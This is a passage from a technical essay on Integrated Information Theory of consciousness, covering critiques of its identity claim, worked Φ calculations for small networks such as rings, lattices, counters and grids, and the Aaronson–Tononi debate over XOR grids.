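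The two views disagree about an imaginary animal that can only ever see a uniform red field. On the strict relational view, nothing makes the field red, because the animal has no other colours for it to resemble. IIT allows the field to be red if the animal's complex specifies the right structure.

In IIT, the quality of an experience is absolute, but it still depends on what the substrate would do in other states. B1 and B2, for example, differed only in how their detectors would have responded to patterns that were not there. The quality does not depend on how the experience compares with the experiences that would occur in those other states.

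Whether an experience exists depends on a comparison between overlapping systems. In the three-unit network, unit a alone has a φ_s of 0.04 ibits, but it is not a complex because it belongs to the pair aB, which has 0.17. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, call the argument from cases like this the Placement Argument. Suppose someone built an exact duplicate of unit a and gave it the same inputs from simple sources that did not form a stronger complex with it. The duplicate would be a complex with a tiny experience, while the original would have no experience of its own. Physical duplicates could then differ in consciousness, which seems to conflict with the idea that an experience is intrinsic to its substrate.

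Fallon and Blackmon suggest that a defender of IIT could deny that the smaller system exists as a separate entity inside the larger one. They note that this is hard to reconcile with the composition postulate, under which subsets of a complex have their own causes and effects. They also cite a report that Tononi accepts that Φ is not strictly intrinsic, because it depends on background conditions. "Absolute" therefore fairly describes IIT's account of quality, but not its criterion for which systems have experiences.

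### Is it a good explanation?

IIT's proponents offer the identity as an inference to a good explanation, without claiming to prove it. They judge it by seven criteria, which Grasso and colleagues illustrate with chemistry. For instance, two substances can contain the same atoms in different arrangements, and chemistry explains why they behave differently. Similarly, IIT has to explain why a particular structure feels like a particular spot, with its size and neighbours. The last column below is an assessment of the accounts of space, time, objects and colour.

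| Criterion | What it requires | How far IIT meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover the presence, quantity and every quality of experience | Partly: objects are unfinished, and colour is a conjecture |
| Synthesis | Explain unlike contents by the same principle | Well for space and time, which share inclusion, connection and fusion |
| Specificity | Explain fine details | In principle, but nobody can check single distinctions |
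| Self-consistency | Use terms in the same way throughout | Well for space and time, loosely for objects |
| System consistency | Fit the rest of science | No new forces, but unusual claims about what exists |
| Simplicity | Use few principles | Few axioms, but many choices in the formulas |
| Scientific validation | Make predictions that could fail | Yes, with most tests still to come |

*The Fundamental Identity* treats the requirement of simplicity as already met, citing five axioms, five postulates, four further principles and "a few auxiliary assumptions". That judgment is generous, because the auxiliary assumptions include how to divide a distinction's strength among its units and how to add distinctions to relations.

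By themselves, the criteria are also a weak guide to how much to believe an explanation. A detective can have a good explanation of a crime and still have the wrong suspect if someone else's guilt would explain the evidence equally well. Grasso and colleagues apply the seven criteria mainly to IIT. Their case would be stronger if they also applied them to rival theories, including the view that space is structured but colours are simple.

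### What bears the structure?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we learn from science only about the structure of the physical world. If a structure is just a pattern of relations, and any set of pairs counts as a relation, then any collection with enough members has that structure.

The six effects a, b, c, ab, bc and abc, for example, had ten two-way relations, in a pattern that put b between a and c. Someone could give six spoons the same labels and call two spoons "related" if their labels share a letter. The spoons would then have the same ten two-way relations. If felt order were identical to this pattern alone, the spoons would have felt order too.

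*The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (2024; 2025 edition) argues that this problem undermines theories of consciousness that ignore it, but disappears if researchers define the structure of experience in the right way. IIT has a natural way to do this because its relations are overlaps among causes and effects, which researchers establish by manipulating the substrate. Labelling spoons creates no such overlap, so the spoons have no Φ-structure of this kind.

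This reply creates a difficulty, because if relations in the physical structure are specific, so are relations in experience. One spot lying inside another is a felt relation, while one distinction covering the units of another is a causal relation. They have the same form, but the example of the spoons showed that this is not enough to make two relations the same. The claim that felt inclusion *is* causal inclusion must then rest on how much it explains.

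A related worry is that causal power describes only what something does, not what has the power. According to Russellian panpsychism, experience, or something like it, is the inner nature of matter. In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Mørch argues that combining this view with IIT would help explain how many tiny experiences could form one larger experience. But she finds the two incompatible as they stand, because of what she calls the coarse-graining problem. One of her solutions would change IIT's exclusion postulate.

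IIT's own answer is less clear. It defines physical existence as the power to make and take a difference, which suggests that the structure needs no further bearer. Yet it treats experience as more basic than physical existence. Signorelli and colleagues ask whether causal power is real independently of any mind or is only a tool for making sense of experience. If it is a tool, the experience itself would seem to bear the structure, and calling the experience identical to the Φ-structure would mean that the structure is a way of describing the experience.

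### Same structure, different feel

In the usual version of the inverted spectrum, the person who sees red where others see green still names, sorts and compares colours exactly as they do. This is a problem for relational views if the similarities among colours are symmetrical, because swapping red with green would then leave every relation unchanged. A common reply is that the similarities are not symmetrical. Dark yellow looks brown, for example, while dark blue still looks blue.

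Under IIT, two people who make the same similarity judgments could still see different hues if their Φ-structures differ. IIT rules out only the stronger form of this inversion, in which the hues differ even though the Φ-structures are the same. That follows from the identity, so it is not evidence that the identity is true.

A defender might answer that people can also imagine water without H₂O, and that imagining it does not make it possible. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the two cases differ, because someone who imagines water without H₂O may really be imagining something that only looks and tastes like water. It is harder to say this about red, because anything that feels exactly like red is an experience of red. Proponents of IIT can reply that introspection doesn't reveal the structure of a hue, so people may not notice when they imagine something impossible. This reply is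 consistent, but it means that people can have an experience without knowing everything about what it is.

The mirror symmetry of the row of eight units creates an inversion that doesn't involve colour. The state with only unit a ON has the same structure as the state with only unit h ON, apart from the units' names. If quality doesn't depend on the names, a star at one end must feel exactly like a star at the other. But if it does, two people could never have experiences with the same quality, because their brains contain different neurons.

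In a brain, small irregularities or links to other grids could plausibly break the symmetry. But this answer also requires that whenever two experiences in one person feel different, their whole structures differ in more than names. Nobody has unfolded enough of a brain to check this.

The requirement suggests a test for colour. If two places in the visual field have kernels with the same structure, and those kernels are embedded in the rest of the complex in the same way, the two places should have the same hue. If one person saw red at one place and green at the other, that would refute the identity. The test doesn't require comparing different people's private experiences.

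### The charge of mistaken identity

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a differentiated network transfers information globally. They conclude that it is a mistake to identify this capacity with consciousness, as IIT does. In their view, IIT therefore implies that systems such as electrical power grids and social networks are conscious. They think projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, better describes the spatial side of experience.

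One reply is that Φ is a single number, whereas IIT identifies an experience with the whole Φ-structure. Global transfer also describes some of these structures poorly. In the row of eight units, a change at one end takes seven steps to reach the other, yet the row has 133 distinctions. This is only a partial answer, because Haun and Tononi did not test whether the row is a complex.

Even if high Φ always went with efficient global transfer, Φ could still measure consciousness, just as temperature is real even though it is mean kinetic energy. Merker and his co-authors need a further reason to think that global transfer can occur without experience. They offer the example of a power grid, which critics are confident feels nothing. IIT's proponents want to test the theory on humans first and then extrapolate to unfamiliar systems. Intuitions about power grids are weak evidence against a theory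 that is well supported in humans, but if several theories explain the human evidence equally well, we can learn little about power grids from it.

Someone who favours projective geometry also has to explain which systems with that geometry have experiences, because a camera's image follows the laws of perspective too.

### Is the description being mistaken for the thing?

According to IIT, an experience is identical to the causal powers that the formulas for a Φ-structure describe. It is not identical to the numbers or diagrams that researchers use to represent the structure, just as temperature is not the number used to report it. Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, notes that IIT gives a mathematical form to physical properties that are not themselves mathematical.

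The answer holds only if the formulas describe those powers correctly. The preprint and the article on IIT 4.0 report different structures for the same five-unit network in the same state, so at most one structure can be right. The identity claim is therefore best understood as applying to whatever structure a correct version of the formalism would describe.

Sánchez-Cañizares also charges that IIT confuses information with causation. He discusses a model frog, devised by IIT researchers, with one neuron that detects a bug on the left and another that detects a bug on the right. A large predator sets off both neurons, and the frog jumps clear. IIT assigns the pair a cause of its own, the predator, in addition to the cause of each neuron. A reductionist can answer that the two neurons and their interactions already explain the jump. On this view, the pair's "cause" is a way of organising information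 and not an extra causal power.

The frog's behaviour can't settle the dispute. The researchers who devised the example grant that an account of single neurons might predict everything that happens, but deny that prediction is the same as causation. The dispute matters for the identity because at least 125 of the 133 distinctions in the row of eight units belong to groups. If the causes and effects of groups are only a way of summarizing what single units do, IIT identifies experience largely with that summary.

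Sánchez-Cañizares is not a reductionist himself. He thinks a maximum of Φ is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and he would add the Aristotelian idea that a thing's form is one of its causes.

### Can anyone check a one-to-one match?

Checking the identity would require two detailed descriptions, obtained independently, one of the experience and one of the Φ-structure. IIT's proponents concede that researchers cannot obtain the first. Albantakis and colleagues write that introspection can characterise the properties of experience "only crudely". Ellia and colleagues add that attention is selective, takes in one thing after another and partly changes the experience being examined. The preprint of IIT 4.0 goes further and describes even a mere spot that someone singles out as a bundle of causal distinctions and relations.

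This concession makes "phenomenal distinction" ambiguous. If the term means something a person can single out, such as a hand or a spot, then one item in experience corresponds to many in the Φ-structure. The match can be one-to-one only if the term means the smallest components of experience, which nobody can observe by introspection.

In the row of eight units, at least three distinctions pick out the spot over c, d and e, so a strict one-to-one match requires at least three separate components of experience at that place. Introspection doesn't reveal these components, and IIT posits them only because the structure contains them.

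Signorelli and colleagues object that IIT's description of experience was never independently validated. They doubt that a few theorists can discover the structure of felt space by examining their own experience, and propose that trained interviewers question hundreds of people and look for what their descriptions share. If IIT's description of experience were wrong, neural data could not make the account correct.

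Ellia and colleagues instead propose going back and forth, using introspection to decide what to look for in the brain and findings about the brain to look for what introspection has missed. Other sciences also refine their descriptions in this way. The risk is that researchers could explain away any mismatch. For example, Haun and Tononi expect the structure of a hexagonal grid to have thickness. Researchers could treat this thickness as evidence against the identity, blame the model, or conclude that people fail to notice it.

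Researchers could reduce this danger by collecting descriptions from people who know nothing about IIT and agreeing, before unfolding the network, on what would count as a mismatch. Such interviews could test whether people experience spots that include and connect to one another, but not whether three distinctions lie at the same place.

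## How does the wiring of a small network change its Φ-structure?

Nobody can unfold a brain to compare its structure with an experience, but researchers can fully unfold networks of a few units. Albantakis and colleagues did this for five networks of six units, A to F, that differ only in their connections. All five are in the state Abcdef, so only A is ON, and every unit follows the same rule:

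$$p(\text{ON}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-4\sum_j w_j u_j\right)}$$

Here $u_j$ is +1 if unit $j$ is ON and −1 if it is OFF, and $w_j$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$. The strengths of each unit's incoming connections add up to 1. If all of a unit's inputs are OFF, it has a 98.2% chance of being OFF at the next step. If its ON and OFF inputs balance, it is equally likely to be ON or OFF.

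| Network | Complexes | What they specify |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Ab, and the single units c, d, e and f | At most three distinctions in Ab and one in each single unit; low Φ |
| Three weakly linked modules | Ab, cd and ef | Two or three distinctions and at most five relations in each; low Φ |
| Directed cycle | All six units (φ_s = 1.74) | Six distinctions and four relations; Φ = 7.65 |
| Specialised lattice | All six units | 27 distinctions and over 1.5 million relations; Φ = 11,452 |
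| Altered lattice | Abef (φ_s = 0.27), and a weak second complex | At most 15 distinctions in Abef |

The cycle and the lattice are both complexes of six units, but Φ is about 1,500 times as large in the lattice.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

In the bottleneck network, all the other units send signals to A and receive signals from it, and these signals are largely redundant. Many different past states could therefore have led to the present state, which IIT calls degeneracy. Marshall and colleagues show how degeneracy reduces intrinsic information in their network of four noiseless units, which has 4 ibits. They gave unit D the same input–output rule as unit A. Two previous states could then have produced the present one, so each was only 50% likely to be its cause. A and D also now always did the same thing, so only eight next states were possible and the present state became twice as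 likely by chance. Intrinsic information fell to ½ × log₂ 8 = 1.5 ibits on the cause side and to 3 ibits on the effect side.

Degeneracy and noise reduce integrated information most in large sets, because a larger set has more possible states over which its causal power can spread. In the bottleneck network, the pair Ab therefore has more integrated information than any larger set that contains it, and each remaining unit forms a complex on its own.

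The modular network splits for a different reason. Strong connections link the units within each pair, and weak ones link the pairs. Replacing the weak signals with noise barely changes what the six units do, whereas cutting through a pair changes a lot. IIT's correction for size sharpens this contrast, because a cut that isolates one pair from the other four units could sever up to 16 connections, and the small loss it causes is compared with the largest loss possible. All six units together still have some integration, but each pair has more, so the exclusion postulate keeps only the pairs.

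Marshall and colleagues measured the effect of such weak points in other four-unit networks by calculating how much of each network's intrinsic information its weakest cut destroys. The cut destroyed 48.1% in a symmetric network with no obvious weak point, 21.2% in a network of two strongly linked pairs with weak links between them, and 10.0% in a network of three strongly linked units with a fourth weakly linked to them.

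### Why a ring is integrated but poor in structure

In the directed cycle, each unit copies the one before it, and the first copies the last. Any smaller set of units is a chain with no path back to its start, so only the full ring is integrated.

This integration can appear suddenly. Marshall and colleagues built up a cluster of five units whose strongest connections formed a ring. The cluster's intrinsic information increased with every unit they added, but φ_s stayed low until the fifth unit closed the ring. Before then, a one-way cut could always separate some of the units without severing a strong connection.

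The six-unit cycle is simple enough to work out by hand. Its weakest cut divides it into two halves and severs two of 18 possible connections. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves that the weakest cut of a ring always severs exactly two connections. If η is the probability that a unit copies correctly, the loss for a ring of $n$ units is

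$$2\eta^n \log_2(2\eta)$$

For six units and η = 0.982, this gives 1.747 ibits, in line with the published 1.74.

This value depends on how IIT breaks ties. A one-way cut between the same two halves severs one of nine possible connections, so its loss relative to its size is the same as the two-way cut's. In a tie, IIT uses the cut with the larger total loss. Using the other cut would halve φ_s. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) isolates the effect of such choices by computing, for small networks, both φ_s and a variant that uses the cut with the smallest loss.

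Although the ring is integrated as a whole, it specifies only six distinctions, one per unit, each with a strength of 0.956 ibits. Each unit has a cause in the unit before it and an effect in the unit after it. A pair of units adds no further distinction, because the two units affect different targets and neither target depends on both of them.

Two of these distinctions can overlap only if their units are two steps apart, so that the effect of one and the cause of the other fall on the unit in between. There are six such overlaps, but in two of them the cause and effect specify different states. A is ON, so its cause has the unit before it ON and its effect has the unit after it ON, while the overlapping distinctions have those units OFF. The other four overlaps are relations. Each has half the strength of a distinction because it covers one of the distinction's two units. The total is 6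 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478 = 7.65 ibits, the published Φ. If all the units were OFF, all six overlaps would count and Φ would be 8.61.

Adding units to a ring increases its Φ only slowly. A ring of 1,000 of these units, all OFF, would have a Φ of about 1,434, an eighth of the six-unit lattice's Φ, and its φ_s would be almost zero. Albantakis and colleagues remark that adding units to a ring does not change its φ_s, but by Tanabe's formula this is exact only without noise. With η = 0.982, a ring of 100 units would have a φ_s of 0.32.

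### A new limit on φ_s

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, changed how IIT measures φ_s. They argue that a system whose next state is certain has no alternatives available to it, and so makes no difference to itself. Such a system could have a high φ_s under the 2023 formula, but under the revised one φ_s cannot exceed $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of the system's specified effect given its present state. If the effect is certain, $p$ is 1 and φ_s is zero. A similar limit applies on the cause side.

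For the ring, the revised value is

$$\varphi_s = \min\{\,2\eta^n \log_2(2\eta),\; -n \log_2 \eta\,\}$$

The second term is only 0.16 for the six-unit ring, so its φ_s falls from 1.74 to 0.16. The ring's φ_s would be highest, at about 0.91 ibits, if its units were noisier and each copied correctly around 90% of the time. The ring remains a complex under both formulas because all its subsets are chains.

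This revision partly reverses the conclusion Albantakis and colleagues drew from the bottleneck network, that units should interact with as little noise as possible. But it matters most for small, reliable networks, because uncertainty accumulates as a system grows. In a ring of 100 units with η = 0.982, the new limit would be 2.6 ibits, well above the 0.32 that the weakest cut allows. The revision can also change which set of units has the highest φ_s, so the complexes in the other 2023 examples might differ under the new formula.

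### Why overlapping inputs multiply relations

The units of the specialised lattice have different input–output functions, but their inputs and outputs partly overlap. This gives groups of units effects that their members lack individually. Suppose that units c and d are both OFF and connect equally strongly to a unit e. The probability that e will be OFF is then 98.2%. If c is OFF but d is random, the probability drops to 74.1%. The pair therefore has an effect on e of about 0.40 ibits that cannot be reduced to the effect of either unit alone. In the ring, no unit receives input from two others, so no group has such an effect.

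Of the lattice's 63 subsets, 27 specify distinctions. Their causes and effects all involve the same six units, so they overlap heavily. Producing 1.5 million relations from six units requires at least one unit to appear, in the same state, in 17 or more of the 27 distinctions. Because those distinctions share that unit, every group of two or more of them counts as a relation.

Nearly all of the lattice's Φ comes from these relations. According to *Upper bounds for integrated information*, the strength of a mechanism's cause or effect cannot exceed the number of connections between the mechanism and its purview, which is at most 36 in a network of six units. Even if all 27 distinctions had a strength of 36, they would contribute less than 9% of Φ.

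The number of relations is very sensitive to small changes in the list of distinctions. The preprint of IIT 4.0 reported 24 distinctions for the same lattice, with over 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. The 2023 article has three more distinctions, but more than twice as many relations and a Φ 70% higher. The lattice has a far higher Φ than the ring in both versions, so this difference between the networks is much more secure than the value 11,452.

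A small change in wiring can also shrink the complex. In the altered lattice, the weakest cut through all six units removes 0.15 ibits, while the weakest cut through Abef removes 0.27. Abef is therefore a complex and the full set of six is not. The two remaining units form a separate, weak complex. In IIT, the causes and effects that all six units specify together don't belong to any experience, even though an observer would still see the six interacting as a well-integrated whole.

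Because the rule is winner-takes-all, gradual changes in the connections could have abrupt effects. If someone slowly strengthened the links between Abef and the other two units, the six-unit set would eventually overtake the four-unit one, and a structure with up to 63 distinctions would replace one with up to 15, although the behaviour of the units had hardly changed. The jump follows from the exclusion postulate, which is one of the less secure parts of the theory. A theory that allowed overlapping systems to be conscious, or degrees of membership, would not require it.

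### Why one-way networks have a φ_s of zero

In a purely feedforward network, signals run only from earlier units to later ones, never back. Suppose A affects B, and B affects C. One of the cuts that IIT considers replaces only the signals from B and C back to A. There are no such signals, so the cut changes nothing. Because φ_s is determined by the cut that makes the least difference, it is zero. The same holds for any number of units and for connections of any strength.

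This result depends on allowing one-way cuts. A cut that always severed connections both ways would disrupt the signal from A to B, and the chain would look integrated. Marshall and colleagues justify one-way cuts by arguing that a unit belongs to a system only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it. In the chain, A affects the other units, but none of them affects A.

More generally, φ_s is zero unless there is a path from every unit to every other unit. Tanabe uses this fact to show that a system's predictions reveal little about its integration. He compares two networks of three units, each of which copies one unit with 75% reliability. In one network the units form a ring, and in the other two units copy each other while the third copies itself. If all the units are ON, the two networks have the same probability of moving to each possible next state. But φ_s is 0.49 ibits for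 the ring and zero for the other network as a whole, although the two units that copy each other have a φ_s of 0.66 ibits on their own. A researcher can tell the networks apart only by seeing what they do from other states.

Albantakis and colleagues note that a feedforward system can carry out any input–output function that a recurrent one can. They conclude that an unconscious system could reproduce any behaviour of a conscious one. In practice this equivalence is limited, because a finite network with no feedback can respond only to a limited stretch of its past. To store information indefinitely, a network needs at least some units that affect themselves, even if no signals pass back between different units.

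### Three ways to count coins

Albantakis and colleagues' coin counters must keep a count of the coins they receive, however long the wait for the next one. Each counter has eight overall states, numbered 0 to 7. It moves to the next state when it receives a coin and otherwise stays in its current state.

The counters use different patterns of ON and OFF units to represent numbers. All three represent 0, 1 and 2 as 000, 100 and 010, but their codes differ after that. A different code requires different connections, because each unit has to switch at different points in the count.

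With these connections, the first counter has almost six times the Φ of the second when both are in state 100. In the third counter, A affects B and C but neither affects A, so its three units do not form a single complex. An ordinary binary counter has the same one-way layout, because its lowest digit flips with every coin regardless of the higher digits, while the higher digits depend on the lower ones.

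Someone who only recorded the sequence of numbered states could not tell the counters apart. Their Φ-structures depend on which units affect which, and a researcher could find that out only by setting individual units and observing the results. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar contrast between a network with a Φ of 391.25 ibits and a computer that always produces the same output as the network but has a Φ below 6 ibits.

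These calculations show that IIT's conclusions about a system do not follow from its behaviour or from the order of its overall states. They do not establish that the three counters would differ in experience, because a functionalist could accept every number and still conclude that Φ measures something irrelevant to consciousness.

Under the revised formula of Mayner and colleagues, φ_s is zero for each counter and all its parts because the counters are noiseless, so none contains a complex at the level of these units. A little noise would restore some integration, but the counters would then make mistakes, and their behaviour would no longer be strictly identical. If unit B switched wrongly, for instance, the first and second counters could end up at different numbers because they use different codes. The general point about function does not depend on this example, which now illustrates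 it less neatly than it did in 2023.

### A silent unit and a disabled one

Albantakis and colleagues also varied the state of a network while keeping its wiring fixed. They took their five-unit network in the state ABcdE and compared what happens when unit E is ON, OFF, or disabled (stuck OFF).

| Unit E | Complex | Distinctions | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (ON) | ABcdE | 23 | 22.26 |
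| Inactive (OFF) | ABcde | 23 | Somewhat lower |
| Disabled (stuck OFF) | ABcd | 14 | 3.35 |

When E switches OFF, φ_s changes only slightly and the number of distinctions stays the same. But many distinctions now have different causes or effects, and fewer relations bind them. According to IIT, the system has a different experience, though not a much smaller one.

Disabling E has a far greater effect. A disabled unit has no causal power, so it is no longer part of the complex. Sixteen of the network's 31 subsets include E, and all of them stop being mechanisms. Of the other 15, 14 specify distinctions, but none of these distinctions can include E in its cause or effect. Losing one of the five units reduces the number of distinctions by 39% and Φ by 85% compared with the original state.

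A snapshot of the units would look the same whether E was inactive or disabled, since A and B are ON and the others OFF in both cases. The comparison is a small computed example of the claim that a silent but working brain area can contribute to experience. With E disabled, the preprint's earlier version of the theory gives 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31, very close to the later figures.

The example also implies that a change in a single unit alters an entire Φ-fold. Albantakis and colleagues expect the effect to be less extreme in larger systems. That seems necessary for the theory to fit experience, because individual neurons constantly change state without people noticing a change in everything they see.

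### How far do these results generalise?

Some of these results hold for networks of any size. A feedforward system always has zero φ_s, because at least one cut makes no difference to it. A copying ring always has a sparse Φ-structure, because each unit has only one input and one output. The number of distinctions and relations in the ring can grow only in proportion to the number of units, and Tanabe's formula gives φ_s for a ring of any length.

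The case for large lattices is weaker. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) explains that the number of units and the organisation of their interactions limit how many distinctions and relations a complex can have, and how strong they can be. A large system of specialised units could therefore have an enormous structure, but a real network may fall well short of the limit. Albantakis and colleagues say their evidence that lattices are especially suitable is preliminary. The six-unit lattice has only one set of connection strengths, one noise level and one state. To show that lattices in general do well, researchers would need to vary all of these and compare the results with those of other networks with the same number of connections.

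It is also uncertain whether a large lattice would remain one complex. A slight change to the six-unit lattice removed two units from its main complex, and a cortex with billions of uneven connections has many more places for a weak cut. Marshall and colleagues' network of eight units split into complexes of five, two and one. The single unit had the highest φ_s of the three (0.49 ibits, compared with 0.12 for the group of five) because it had a strong connection to itself.

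Albantakis and colleagues nevertheless see parallels between the small networks and the brain. The cerebellum is highly modular and does not seem to contribute to consciousness, although it has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus resemble directed cycles and also do not seem to contribute directly. The posterior cortex resembles a dense lattice, and IIT's proponents consider it the likely main substrate of experience. In early slow-wave sleep, neurons tend to fall silent after they have been active, which can stop cortical regions from affecting one another and so create weak points without changing the anatomy.

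These parallels make the theory's view of the brain easier to understand, but they add little independent support for it. Neuroscientists knew that damage to the cerebellum leaves consciousness largely intact before anyone computed the six-unit networks, and other theories can also explain this. The comparison with posterior cortex is also incomplete, because the lattice in the 2023 article consists of units with different functions, whereas Haun and Tononi's row of eight units repeats the same simple unit. The high Φ of a specialised lattice therefore does not show that a uniform grid would form a single complex or have a comparably rich structure.

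## Would a grid of simple parts have an experience of space?

IIT implies that two systems can perform the same spatial task while only one of them experiences space. Grasso and colleagues built two networks to show this in *Of maps and grids* (2021). Both networks turn a simulated eye towards a bright dot, and they differ only in whether neighbouring units in the middle layer connect to each other.

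### Two networks that follow a dot

Each network has three layers. Seven receptors form a small retina. Each receptor sends a signal to one of seven middle units, A to G, which stand for a visual area of the brain, and these drive four "muscle" units that pull the eye left or right. No signals run back to an earlier layer. Every middle unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and one of strength 0.4 from its receptor. In the network called the map, the middle layer has no other connections. In the grid, neighbours also affect each other with a strength of 0.075. A middle unit switches ON with probability

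$$p(\text{ON}) = \frac{x^5}{0.63^5 + x^5}$$

where $x$ is the total strength of its connections from units that are ON.

If the active units lie mostly to one side of the central unit D, the muscles pull unequally and the eye turns until the dot falls on the central receptor. Over 2,000 simulations, both networks typically centred a dot from the edge of the retina within 50 time steps, and their median paths were indistinguishable. A researcher could read the dot's position equally well from either network. The extra connections only made the grid units switch ON slightly sooner and OFF slightly later.

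When unfolded, the map broke up into seven separate units, each with one distinction over itself, while the grid formed a single complex with 79 distinctions. Seven of these belonged to single units, 11 to pairs of units no more than two places apart, and the rest to larger groups. The grid's distinctions had the four properties that IIT assigns to felt space. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the grid, unlike the map, can account for an extended visual field.

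They also predict what would happen if someone scrambled the connections from the receptors to the middle layer and rearranged those to the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow the dot much as before. But a dot gliding across the retina would now activate the grid's units in a jumbled order, so according to IIT it would seem to jump from place to place.

As with the coin counters, the difference in structure doesn't show that the networks differ in experience. A functionalist would expect neither to feel anything, since turning an eye towards a dot can be a reflex. Grasso and colleagues modelled the map on pretectal nuclei, small groups of cells below the cortex that are generally thought to control such reflexes unconsciously.

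### Does this grid hold together under IIT 4.0?

The 2021 paper predates the rule that φ_s alone selects the complex, and its grid is a weak candidate under that rule. When all the receptors and middle units are OFF, applying the 2023 formula to the published connection strengths gives the whole grid a φ_s below 0.0001 ibits. The value is this low because cutting the grid into parts severs only the connections between neighbours, which have almost no effect in this state. One active neighbour would raise an inactive unit's chance of switching ON from zero to about 0.002%.

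Each unit's connection to itself matters far more. A unit that is OFF is certain to stay OFF, but if noise replaced its connection to itself, it would be OFF only about 55% of the time. A single unit therefore has a φ_s of about 0.8 ibits. This is higher than the φ_s of any larger set of units, so the grid breaks up into seven complexes, as the map does.

Haun and Tononi's row of eight units has the same problem. When all its units are OFF, the same formula gives the row a φ_s of at most 0.01 ibits, compared with about 0.6 for a single unit. The 2025 revision by Mayner, Marshall and Tononi doesn't solve the problem for either network. Their inactive units are certain to stay OFF, so φ_s would be zero for each network and every part of it.

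Other grids might still form a single complex, for example if their units depended more on their neighbours and less on themselves. A grid in the brain could also belong to a larger complex that other connections hold together. But the contrast between map and grid needs a new example before it can support the current version of the theory.

### Aaronson's objection

Some critics think it absurd that a grid could be conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that IIT gives enormous amounts of consciousness to systems that plainly have none. He used a simplified version of an older measure, which divides a system into two parts and measures how much each part's next state depends on the other. Φ is the amount of dependence for the division where it is lowest relative to the size of the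 smaller part.

Aaronson's main example is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table called a Vandermonde matrix. Every output depends on every input, and any group of outputs carries as much information as it can about any group of inputs. CDs and DVDs use this kind of operation to correct errors. Aaronson showed that a slightly altered version has a Φ equal to half the information the system can hold. A large enough version would therefore have a higher Φ than any plausible value for a human brain.

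Aaronson altered the original system because all its divisions tied, which left Φ undefined. He repeated some rows of the table, which made the system less integrated in the ordinary sense but gave it a definite, high Φ. He took this as a sign that the measure was fragile. IIT 4.0 has an explicit rule for these ties, so this part of his criticism applies mainly to the older measure.

A real device might need many gates, each with only a few connections, but Aaronson argues that this need not bring Φ back down, because sparse networks can also integrate information well. In an expander graph, every group of gates connects to a larger group of other gates, even if each gate has only about three wires. The gates can all be XOR gates, which switch ON if an odd number of their inputs are ON. Feeding the outputs back in and repeating the process would answer the further objection that these systems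 only turn inputs into outputs.

In a later post about IIT, Aaronson explained that he objects to the seemingly arbitrary way the theory determines which simple things have a great deal of experience. He doesn't object to the idea that simple things might have a little.

### Tononi's reply

Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and summarises in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The theory was then at version IIT 3.0. Tononi accepted Aaronson's conclusion and went further, saying a plain square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough.

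On Aaronson's measure, a square grid of $n$ gates has a Φ of about $\sqrt{n}$, because a cut through the middle crosses about $\sqrt{n}$ connections. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ of around 1,000. A line of gates can be cut at a single point however long it is, so its Φ stays tiny. Pruss (2024) points out in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid keeps its high Φ even if every gate is at 0 and nothing ever changes.

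Tononi's positive argument was an early version of the account of space that he and Haun published in 2019. Someone who stares at a blank screen is aware of countless locations and of how they are related, and a grid can specify those relations.

Aaronson points out that people also experience the order of points along a rope, and asks why a line of gates should then lack experience under IIT. This is a better reply than his joke that having an experience of a wall doesn't mean the wall has one. The joke misses the point because the grid that matters is in the viewer's brain.

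Tononi's argument has a larger gap. Even if grids in the cortex account for the spatial part of human experience, they do so in a brain that also remembers, attends and acts. Perhaps a grid adds extendedness only to a system that is conscious for other reasons. Damage to the cortical grids would still remove felt space in that case, so finding that it does can't show that an isolated grid would experience anything. Tononi needs IIT's identity claim to conclude that it would.

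### A line of gates with an enormous Φ

In IIT 4.0, the weakest cut determines φ_s rather than Φ, which changes what Aaronson's calculation means. A system with a modest φ_s can still have a huge Φ, as long as its φ_s is higher than that of every overlapping set. The new answer to Aaronson's question about the rope is therefore that a line may have a rich structure.

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) proves that a line of units bent into a ring can be a complex. Each unit switches ON if an odd number of units are ON among itself and its next two clockwise neighbours. Under the 2023 definitions, the whole ring is a complex because its φ_s is above 4 ibits, while every smaller set of its units stays below 4. The proof covers every ring of at least eight units whose length is not a multiple of three. The ring's φ_s stays below 8 ibits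 however long it is, because a one-way cut between two halves disrupts only two units and IIT corrects for size.

Φ grows very rapidly with the number of units. If all the units are ON, they stay ON, and every run of three or more neighbouring units specifies a distinction. In a ring of 20 units, at least 50 of these distinctions include the same unit in the same state, which gives more than 10¹⁵ relations. Mayeux can guarantee only a very low strength for each relation, but the total is at least 26 million ibits. For 40 units, it is at least 10⁴⁶ ibits. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has verified both theorems.

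Aaronson's objection is stronger in one respect under the 2023 formula than it was in 2014, because it no longer requires a vast array. A ring of 40 identical gates that never change is enough to produce an extremely large Φ. Nobody knows the Φ of a human brain, so this doesn't show that the ring's is higher.

The result is different under the 2025 revision, where φ_s is zero for the ring and all its parts because Mayeux's units are noiseless. But a little noise could undo this defence. If each of 20 units broke its rule 2% of the time, the revised limit on φ_s would rise from zero to about 0.58 ibits, and the ring might be a complex again. Mayeux's theorems also concern only φ_s and Φ, so they don't establish that the ring's distinctions have the four properties of felt space.

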